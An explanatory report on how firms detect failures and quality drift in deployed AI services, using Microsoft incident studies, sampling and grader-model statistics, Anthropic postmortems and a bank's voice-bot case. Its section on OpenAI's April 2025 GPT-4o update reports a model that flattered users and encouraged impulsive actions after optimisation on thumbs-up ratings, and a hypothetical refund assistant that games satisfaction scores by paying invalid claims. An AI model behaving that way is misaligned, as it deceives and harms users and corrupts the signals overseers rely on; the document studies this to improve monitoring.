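Ordinary monitors catch some faults in generative AI services. Pandey and Singh list three loud failures in the software that runs language models, including a storm of automatic retries. Engineers investigated all three promptly and fixed or contained them in later releases. Pandey and Singh also list silent faults, such as software dropping earlier turns of a conversation or substituting a cheaper model. They expect users to experience such a fault as a vague, intermittent loss of quality that nobody could trace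 to a cause.

Chen and colleagues compared how Microsoft detected hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents and an equal number from other cloud services, all dating from June 2020 to February 2024. The study reports repair times in normalised units because Microsoft does not publish the actual times.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
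| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean time to mitigation, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The people counted in the first row include Microsoft's engineers as well as customers. Monitors found most generative AI incidents, and about nine in ten of their alarms were real. But people found almost three times as large a share of generative AI incidents as of incidents in other services.

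Chen and colleagues examined a smaller set of high-severity incidents by hand. In 14.5% of them, the service returned invalid output without an error. Most of these were low-quality responses, and the rest were faults in content filters, which let harmful text through or blocked valid requests. Users often found and reported such incidents.

But invalid output probably does not explain the whole difference. Suppose it made up 14.5% of all generative AI incidents, the same share as among severe incidents, and people reported every case. They would still have reported about 28% of the remaining incidents, twice the share for other cloud services. Invalid output would have to make up about 29% of all generative AI incidents to explain the whole gap. This is only a rough check, because its share of all incidents could differ from its share of severe ones.

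It does fit Chen and colleagues' other explanation, immature monitoring. Of the generative AI services they studied, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. In Bajaj's terms, much of the blindness was incidental, and Microsoft could reduce it by installing better monitors. Bajaj suggests some that go only slightly beyond standard telemetry, such as monitors for the typical length of answers and the age of the documents a system retrieves.

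Generative AI failures are also harder to diagnose, because gibberish from a model can come from a faulty processor, a wrong setting, a software bug or a customer's misuse, and the symptom does not show which. Generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate on average as other incidents, and longer for every type of repair. Incidents reported by monitors were resolved faster than those reported by people, partly because the alerts often linked to troubleshooting guides. Monitors may also find faults that are easier to repair, so the study does not show how much time better detection would save.

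The study covers one provider, and its data ended almost three years ago. Many of the services were unfinished, so the gap may have narrowed as they matured. But ordinary firms could do worse, because Microsoft employs specialists to run these services and a retailer that uses an AI assistant may not. An incident database also contains only failures that somebody found, so monitors missed more than 38.3% of all failures if any went unnoticed.

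*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a newer study from Microsoft, covers all 156 high-severity incidents on a platform for running AI models between April and June 2025. In 115 of them (74%), an automatic alert fired before customers reported the problem. This does not show an improvement on the earlier 61.7%, because the study covers only one platform, leaves out less severe incidents and defines automatic detection differently.

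The study by Ranganathan and colleagues shows how well monitors perform on the failures that suit them best. The researchers recorded an error code for all 156 incidents, but automatic detection missed 41 of them. Their reasons for the gaps in monitoring include little-used parts of the service, misconfigured alerts and thresholds that were set too loosely. Some bad outputs were detected, but only because they broke something else. Under heavy load, for example, the platform sometimes produced malformed speech data, which caused errors in the software that tried to read it.

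Alerts also create considerable work. In 75 of the 156 incidents, engineers took no action or only watched because the problem was temporary or fixed itself, but someone still had to look at each incident and decide what to do.

### What firms actually monitor

*State of AI Engineering* reports how often AI services return errors, using data from more than a thousand customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring software. In February 2026, 5% of these customers' calls to language models returned an error, and 60% of those errors came from exceeding the supplier's usage limits. In March, 2% of calls failed, almost a third of them because of these limits. Saturation is therefore a problem for firms that rent their models, and the standard signals catch it. Applications can often retry a failed call, so not every failed call affects a user. The data do not measure whether the answers from the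 98% of calls that succeeded in March were correct, and they cover only firms that already pay for monitoring.

*AI in observability in 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,300 respondents by another vendor, Grafana Labs, found that 14% used monitoring designed for applications built on language models in production, up from 5% a year earlier. The share who said it was not on their radar fell from 42% to 29%. The 86% without such monitoring may include respondents who had no AI applications and others who watched theirs with general IT tools. Grafana Labs calls the result probably the least reliable statistic in its survey because use of AI was changing so quickly. The respondents also work in monitoring, so firms in general may do less of this monitoring.

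Independent evidence about what teams collect is more detailed but comes from far fewer firms. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Six of the groups tracked statistics on their models' predictions, such as the share of customers a model flags, and five tracked statistics on their models' input data. Four tracked the actions that followed from the predictions, and four tracked outcomes such as conversion rates. Only three mentioned latency, throughput or similar measures of the running service.

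The low figure for latency does not necessarily mean that nobody was watching the servers. Leest and colleagues asked open questions about past incidents instead of using a checklist, and another department may have been responsible for the infrastructure. The study also covered machine learning systems in general, and many of these produce a score or a category, which is easier to track than free text.

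Of the seven teams in the focus groups, two tracked both outcomes and the health of the running service, two tracked only outcomes, one tracked only service health, and two mentioned neither. The sample is too small to establish a correlation between the two kinds of measurement, but it shows that a team can have either one without the other.

Ordinary signals sometimes exposed faults in the data. One team saw a sharp fall in throughput and found that an input from another system was arriving empty. At another organisation, a faulty filter excluded a quarter of the data, and the team noticed only after a few months. Many teams relied on people to notice bad output, and one participant described colleagues as "our monitoring tool".

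Some firms do routinely check the content of answers. Computer Weekly's *Why AI is forcing enterprises to rethink observability* reports that engineers at the airline Virgin Atlantic assess its AI concierge's replies for accuracy, tone and appropriateness, and also monitor its infrastructure. But there is little evidence on how well the available tools detect failures in use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of the 78 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated the monitoring in live operation. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from outside the academic literature, and much of it was vendors' claims about their own products.

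## Wrong answers and slow drift

A wrong refusal at the refund desk produces the same telemetry as a correct one, so the retailer needs ground truth to notice the error. It also needs a baseline and case-level records to notice that errors are becoming more common. It needs the same kinds of data to find out whether the assistant saves money without making worse decisions.

Measuring the benefit and detecting drift overlap only partly, because they can use different baselines. To measure the benefit, the retailer must know how staff performed when they decided refunds. To detect drift, it needs only the assistant's own error rate from an earlier period. A retailer that recorded nothing before it introduced the assistant can still start recording error rates now and use them to detect later drift.

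### Reviewing a random sample

To check a decision, staff need a record of the customer's message, the order, the decision and the refund policy in force that day. They also need a complete list of decisions to sample from.

On an average day, staff find four errors in 200 random checks, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 5%. After 30 days, 120 errors in 6,000 checks narrow the range to between 1.6% and 2.4%.

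Suppose the error rate then rises to 3%. If the retailer knows the old rate, this is how many cases staff must review to detect the rise:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ is the new one. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the same standard as for a benefit trial. The retailer needs about 1,750 cases, or nine days of review. During that time, the assistant makes about 900 more wrong decisions than it would have at the old rate. If the retailer didn't know the old rate, it would have to compare a sample from each period, with about 3,800 cases in each.

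| Rise in error rate | Cases needed with a known baseline | Days at 200 a day | Cases needed from each period without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 480 | 3 | 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | 1,750 | 9 | 3,800 |
| 2% to 2.5% | 6,600 | 33 | 13,800 |

If errors had already risen when the reviews began, staff would have to check old decisions, which is possible only if the retailer kept the records. The baseline is usually an estimate too. With a baseline of 6,000 earlier reviews, the retailer needs about 2,700 new reviews, or two weeks of work, to detect a rise to 3%.

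Random review is much worse at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 occurs about once a day at the refund desk. Staff see 2% of cases, so they will take 50 days on average to come across it. There is a 36% chance that they still won't have seen it by then, and the retailer would have to wait about 150 days to be 95% sure of seeing it. Staff will also have found around 200 ordinary errors in the first 50 days, so they may not recognise the rare one as a separate fault. If the fault is a £5,000 refund for a £20 kettle, the retailer would do better to check every large payment.

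A fault confined to one group of cases can also barely change the overall error rate. Suppose customers make 20 valid claims a day about one brand of kettle and the assistant refuses them all. The overall error rate rises from 2% to about 2.2%, and reviewers would need to check about 40,000 randomly chosen cases, which would take more than six months, to detect the increase. But the refusal rate for the kettle rises to 100% on the first day. The retailer can see this without knowing the correct answer to any claim, provided its records show the product and it knows the usual refusal rate.

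Reviewers also make mistakes. If a new reviewer wrongly faults 1% of correct decisions, the measured error rate rises from 2% to about 3%, which looks just like drift. The retailer can test for this by giving reviewers some cases that colleagues have already judged.

Reviewers can check the writing assistant's drafts on narrow questions that have correct answers, such as whether every figure in a summary matches the source document.

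### What a grader model adds

A grader model could check all 10,000 refund decisions. Its *sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct decisions it leaves unflagged. Suppose these are 90% and 95%. With a 2% error rate, an average day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 180 | 20 | 200 |
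| Correct decisions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flags are real errors, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one. The grader still helps staff find errors to fix. If they spend their 200 daily checks on randomly chosen flags, they find about 54 errors, compared with about four if they check randomly chosen decisions.

It is less useful for estimating the error rate. The grader flags 6.7% of decisions, more than three times the true rate. The flagged rate is the sum of the errors it catches and the correct decisions it wrongly flags:

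flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for grader models:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund desk this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%.

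Uncorrected scores can overstate or understate a system's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its scores are too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

To use the correction, the retailer must know the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which it can estimate only from cases that people have checked. When the error rate is low, this takes a lot of checking. Suppose staff check 1,000 random decisions. If they count the errors directly, they can estimate the error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. If they instead use those 1,000 cases to calibrate the grader, and then correct its flags for a full day, covering ten times as many cases, the margin nearly doubles, to about 1.7 points, by Lee and colleagues'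 variance formula.

A wrong assumption about specificity distorts the estimate most, because specificity applies to the 98% of decisions that are correct. If it is really 94% and the retailer assumes 95%, the formula turns a true error rate of 2% into 3.2%. Lee and colleagues don't recommend graders everywhere, and they work out when a grader gives a more reliable estimate than people alone. In one of their examples, about 200 human-checked cases narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points. That might be precise enough for a rough comparison of two models, but not for distinguishing 2% from 3%. Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree on the right answer or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements.

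PPI++, a method described by Fiedler (2026) in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts with the rate people found in their sample and adjusts it if the grader flags a different share of the sample than of all cases. With the refund grader, this would cut the number of human checks needed for a given precision by about 23%.

Graders can be far more useful for detecting a change. If errors rise to 3% and the grader's accuracy stays the same, the share of decisions it flags rises from 6.7% to 7.6%. About 7,000 decisions are enough to detect that increase, which is less than a day's work for the assistant, compared with nine days for human review. But a one-point fall in the grader's specificity would increase flags by almost the same amount. Staff can tell the two causes apart by checking 200 flags, because the share that are real errors would rise to 36% if errors had increased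 and fall to 23% if specificity had fallen.

The grader could also miss the rise altogether. If the additional errors are of a new kind that it flags at the same 5% rate as correct decisions, the flagged rate stays at 6.7%. Only a review of unflagged cases would find those errors, so the retailer should keep some of its 200 daily checks for a random sample.

### How reliable graders are

The assumption that a grader's accuracy stays constant is a strong one. Fiedler measures accuracy with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than guessing, and the invented refund grader scores 0.85. Fiedler had two models grade two smaller models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions widely used to test language models.

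| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The same grader could judge one model's answers fairly well and be close to useless on another's, even in the same subject. When Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's biology answers, the confidence interval included zero.

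These differences matter when someone calibrates a grader on one model's answers and reuses the figures for another model. In the biology test, reusing the figures led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting the comparison made it worse when the gap in J between the models was large enough.

A retailer whose supplier updates the refund model is in the same position, because it calibrated its grader on the old model's decisions. It needs new human-checked cases just when it most wants a quick automatic answer. The case study covers only small models and exam questions, so a stronger grader that is given the refund policy may well do better, but the retailer would have to check to find out.

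Fiedler also notes that researchers routinely publish raw grader scores without a correction or a confidence interval. Practitioners seem to have the same habit. Rao and colleagues report that a participant at one of the NIST workshops called the uncertainty of monitoring results "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### Three sources of drift

Error rates can change for different reasons, and a method that detects one kind of change may be blind to another.

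- *The inputs change.* After Christmas, the refund desk receives more claims about toys, which the assistant handles less well than kettles.
- *The model changes.* The supplier replaces the model behind the same product name, or an engineer at the retailer edits the assistant's instructions.
- *The correct answer changes.* The retailer extends its return period from 30 to 60 days and nobody tells the assistant. A claim made on day 45 used to be invalid and is now valid, but the assistant still refuses it.

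Researchers call the first of these data drift or feature drift, and the third concept drift. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, adds prediction drift, a change in the mix of a model's outputs. According to the review, changes in inputs and predictions may be harmless. Concept drift is usually harmful, and it is hard to detect because the monitoring system doesn't observe the correct answers.

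Much of this vocabulary dates from when firms trained their own models and so knew when those models changed. A firm that rents a language model may not know, so model changes should be listed separately. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases.

### Ways of detecting drift

#### Distribution tests

A distribution test checks whether recent data differ from a reference period by more than chance would explain. The retailer could compare this week's mix of products, languages and claim amounts with last month's. It could run the same test on the assistant's decisions, such as the share of claims it refuses.

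These tests don't need correct answers, but with a lot of data they detect too many changes. The refund desk gets 70,000 requests a week, enough to detect a change in the share of toy claims from 5% to about 5.3%. Almost any two weeks differ by that much in some respect, so engineers often set a minimum size for a change to trigger an alert. Leest and colleagues quote one rule that sends an alert if the share of premium accounts shifts by more than ten per cent. Such rules often reflect one engineer's judgment and may exist only in chat messages or personal notes.

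The test also does not explain the change. Leest and colleagues describe a website with a model that predicts which customers will leave. An engineer gets an alert that page visits by younger users have suddenly dropped. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have skewed the traffic for a few days, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or somebody may have changed a data format, making the numbers wrong. To decide, the engineer has to look at campaign dates, error logs and market news, none of which are in the model's data.

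Naveed and colleagues say in their 2026 review that business results can help show whether the change matters. They give the example of a recommendation model whose test accuracy holds steady while users become less satisfied.

A distribution test cannot detect the unannounced change in the return period, because customers send the same kinds of claims as before and the assistant gives the same answers. It can also miss a model update that causes 100 more wrong refusals and 100 more wrong payments a day, because the share of refusals stays the same.

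#### Cumulative-sum charts

The sample sizes given earlier are for a single test. If the retailer repeated the test every day until it gave a positive result, the risk of a false alarm would soon be far above 5%. A cumulative-sum chart is a method for continuous checking. It keeps a running total of small excesses, so that several slightly bad days add up. Each day the retailer calculates:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + errors found today − 5)

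Staff find about four errors a day at a 2% error rate and six at 3%, so the allowance of five falls between the two. At the old rate, the total tends to shrink by one a day until it reaches zero. After the rise, it tends to grow by one a day. If the retailer sets the alarm at a total of 10, it gets roughly one false alarm a year and detects the rise after about ten days on average. A rise to 4% takes about four days to detect. After a rise to 2.3%, staff would still find fewer than five errors a day on average, and detection would take around two months.

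The chart responds to all three kinds of drift, as long as they cause errors that the reviewers recognise. If the reviewers don't know about the new return period, they will mark the wrong refusals as correct.

#### Estimates without correct answers

Some models attach a probability to each decision, so the firm can estimate how many decisions are wrong without checking any. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure of 9,000 decisions and 89% sure of another 1,000, which are more difficult. If its confidence is accurate, about 90 of the first group and 110 of the second are wrong, or 2% overall. If the difficult cases then double to 2,000 of the 10,000, the estimate rises to 80 + 220 errors, or 3%.

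This works only while the 89% group is right 89% of the time, and the retailer can check that only against reviewed cases. After the return period changes, the assistant refuses day-45 claims with the same confidence as before, so the estimate stays at 2%. A model update can also change how closely the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy. The supplier of a language model may not provide a usable probability at all.

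Firms have a strong reason to try such substitutes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 papers, reports that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so teams use changes in its inputs or predictions as stand-ins for performance.

#### Rerunning a fixed test set

The retailer could send the assistant the same 1,000 old requests every night and score its replies against known correct answers. Because the requests and correct answers stay the same, a change in the score beyond random variation suggests that the assistant has changed.

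Because the cases are identical each time, the comparison can be more sensitive than one between two random samples. Suppose an update raises errors from 20 to 30 in a set of only 1,000 cases. The difference is statistically significant if the assistant now gets 15 cases wrong that it used to get right, and five right that it used to get wrong. The retailer should first run the set several times with no update to see how many answers change by chance.

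Like the scheduled test requests, a fixed set covers only the cases in it, and it becomes less representative as customers' claims change. The old answer to a day-45 claim also still counts as correct until somebody corrects the answer key.

The table shows which changes each method can detect.

| Method | Inputs change | Model changes | Correct answer changes | Human-checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
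| Distribution test | Yes, including harmless changes | Only if the mix of outputs shifts | No | None |
| Cumulative-sum chart | Yes, if errors rise | Yes, if errors rise | Yes, if reviewers know the new answer | A new sample every day |
| Estimate from the model's confidence | Often | Unreliably | No | Some, to check the confidence |
| Fixed test set | No | Yes, on the cases it contains | Only after someone updates the answers | One set, with updates |

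The methods that need no human-checked answers are cheap, but none of them catches the outdated return period.

### Correct answers that arrive late or never

Firms learn some correct answers without looking for them, but too late for a quick alarm. Suppose one week's refund decisions eventually lead to 40 successful appeals, half of them within the first week. If wrong refusals double, the newest week's decisions will eventually lead to 80, but only 40 will have arrived after a week. A manager who compares that 40 with the final total for an earlier week will see nothing unusual. The retailer has to compare the weeks' counts after the same amount of time, which requires the dates of both the decision and the appeal in each case record.

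In other cases, a firm never learns whether a prediction was right, because acting on it can erase the evidence. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. After the refund assistant refuses a claim, the customer may throw the kettle away, and then nobody can check whether it was broken.

The same problem arises when a firm acts to prevent an outcome that a model predicts. If the model predicts that a customer will leave, the firm may offer a discount. If the customer then stays, the record doesn't show whether the prediction was wrong or the discount worked.

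A firm can recover some of this evidence by treating a few random cases differently. The retailer could ask 50 randomly chosen customers a day to send the item back at the retailer's expense, regardless of the assistant's decision, and have staff inspect it. The firm with the discount could withhold it from a random tenth of the customers the model predicts will leave. If most of them stay anyway, the model is overestimating the risk. Comparing this group with the customers who got the discount also shows how much the discount achieves, so the same group both tests for failure and measures the benefit.

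Errors that leave no evidence can also spread. If the retailer later gives the assistant its own past decisions as examples to learn from, every wrong refusal that nobody challenged will be included as a correct answer. Leest and colleagues list such feedback loops, in which a model's outputs shape its later inputs, among the things firms should monitor.

### Complaints as a detector

Many firms rely on users to notice bad answers. The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues classes this as manual monitoring. Complaints cost nothing to collect and often come from people who know the correct answer. How quickly complaints reveal a fault depends on how the errors are distributed.

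Suppose half of the assistant's 200 daily errors are wrong refusals and one in 20 of the affected customers complains, which makes five justified complaints a day. Suppose another 20 complaints a day come from customers whose claims the assistant was right to refuse. If the error rate rises uniformly from 2% to 3%, total complaints go from 25 a day to 27.5, and the retailer would need about a month to distinguish this from ordinary variation. The kettle fault adds only one complaint a day, but all of these complaints are about the same kettle, so an attentive complaints team could notice within a week.

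Complaints don't reveal wrong payments. Users of the writing assistant can complain only about the errors they spot, and a false figure in a fluent summary is easy to overlook.

People also complain when no one can find a fault. In August 2024, users reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had become less helpful. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Anthropic said that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it had not changed the model or the software that runs it. Either the users were mistaken or the investigation missed something, and outsiders could not tell which. A year later, real faults did cause similar complaints.

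### Two postmortems from Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when its models gave worse answers and its own tests did not detect the decline. The company builds and evaluates models for a living, so a lack of skill or equipment probably doesn't explain why the tests missed it.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs from August and September 2025. The first appeared on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,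 had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on one type of chip. The models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors.

The third bug was in the step that selects the next token. For speed, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, sometimes made it drop the most probable one. A workaround for a related problem had masked this fault since December 2024 without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools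 could change the outcome.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), their early reports looked like normal variation, and the company began to investigate only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. Detecting the first bug therefore took about three weeks. In an incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

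McAllister gives several reasons why the company's own checks failed:

- The evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not easily examine the bad answers.
- Each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, and the reports seemed to contradict one another.
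- Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent technical changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's routine change.

The first bug was hard to detect by sampling at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of answers were already wrong and that misrouting made a tenth of the affected answers wrong. When misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, the error rate would rise by 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 240,000 checked answers. At the 16% peak, about 730 would be enough. In both cases, the test requests would have to go through the same routing system as customers' requests. One of the remedies Anthropic announced was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

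The other remedies included more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating users' reports. According to InfoQ, the software engineer Mike Hearn criticised the plan for relying on more evaluations when ordinary unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, seemed to be missing. The criticism applies better to the compiler fault than to the misrouting, which occurred only when the parts worked together.

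Seven months later, on 23 April 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces a new wave of complaints to three changes in its products. The underlying models had not changed.

| Problem | Start | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
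| Most probable token dropped | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 10 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In the first of the three problems of 2026, Anthropic deliberately reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Its tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users cared about the difference. InfoQ (2026) therefore oversimplifies this case when it concludes that internal evaluations and staff use caught none of the three problems. Anthropic's evaluations could measure the drop in quality, but deciding whether faster answers justified that drop required knowing what the answers were worth to users, which is a question about benefits.

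The second problem was a silent failure. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments hid the symptoms, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug also made requests more expensive to process, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. A rise in cost per task was therefore a possible early sign of the bug.

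The third problem came from an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of its instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The company could have measured the loss before the release, so in Bajaj's terms the blindness was incidental.

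By then the press was covering the complaints. A week before the postmortem, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted a senior director at the chip maker AMD, who had written that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and users who felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. Anthropic said it was able to find the faults because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. It promised to have more staff use the exact version customers get, and to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions.

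A firm that rents a model can't judge its own system by other customers' complaints. The 2026 problems did not affect firms that connected their own software directly to Anthropic's models. In 2025, the misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests sent through Amazon's cloud service, compared with 16% at the overall peak. A retailer using the Amazon service could have read weeks of alarming posts while its refund assistant worked almost normally. It would have needed its own test set or a review of sampled outputs to know that the assistant was working.

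## Failures that leave the benefit figures looking good

A firm can measure the benefit of an AI system well and still miss its failures. Some failures barely change the benefit figure because they harm only a few people, and others don't affect it because the firm never counted the harm. A failure can even improve the figure, as when an assistant raises customer satisfaction by paying claims it should refuse.

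### Harm to a few people

Suppose the refund assistant saves the retailer £2 on each of its 10,000 daily requests, or £20,000 a day, but wrongly refuses 50 customers £100 each. If the retailer tracks only handling time, it would report the full £20,000, because a wrong refusal takes no longer than a correct one. Subtracting the customers' losses would still leave a gain of £15,000, and the number of harmed customers could rise from 50 to 200 a day before that gain disappeared.

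A larger trial would not solve this. It would estimate the average gain of £1.50 per request more precisely, but an assistant that saved £1.50 on every request and harmed nobody would have the same average. To tell the two apart, the retailer has to look at individual cases, for example by counting the customers who lost more than £50. It can use the case-level records from a benefit trial to find this kind of concentrated harm, provided they include later corrections.

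### Metrics that lose their link to the goal

A metric can be a good guide until a firm starts to optimise for it. Suppose 7,000 of the day's refund claims are valid and 3,000 are not, and that customers give a thumbs-up if they get their money and a thumbs-down if they don't. An assistant that decides every claim correctly scores 70%. If the score falls to 68%, wrong refusals are a likely cause, so the drop is a useful warning.

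Suppose the retailer tests many versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the highest score. No version can score above 70% without paying invalid claims, and one that pays 1,000 of them a day scores 80%. At £20 a claim, those payments cost £20,000 a day, as much as the assistant saves on handling. The handling figure may improve, because customers who get their money don't appeal. A measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

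Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

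Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Those users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate people. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test to check this, and the company released the model because of the positive signals from users.

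The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and users complained almost immediately. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days, but that figure covers only the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that company leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had included among the updates he called too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

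One objection is that OpenAI simply measured the wrong benefit, because an answer that people like may not help them. OpenAI partly agrees. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Giving it more weight might have exposed the general flattery, but an average of long-term satisfaction could still miss severe harm to a small number of people.

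The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. After releasing a less validating model in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. Some of them would have had these symptoms anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. A trial would need about 34,000 users in each group to detect a doubling of that rate to 0.14%, and the firm would have to search their conversations for such signs. In early 2025, OpenAI was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

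### Savings in customer service

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that employees told the union calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts.

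In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union said managers had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months. Neither statement gives total call volumes, so the size of the increase is unclear.

Both accounts of the calls could be partly right. Suppose staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week and demand grows to 55,000. If the bot handles 2,000, it saves real work, but staff still have to answer 53,000, more than before. The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week, spread over 45 jobs, is about nine calls per person per working day, which would fill a full-time job only if each call took most of an hour. The bank may have had other reasons for the number of cuts. Nothing in these accounts shows that the bot malfunctioned,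 so the case is better evidence of a misleading benefit figure than of an undetected AI failure. The overtime offers were a sign of trouble that the bank could see without calculating the bot's return.

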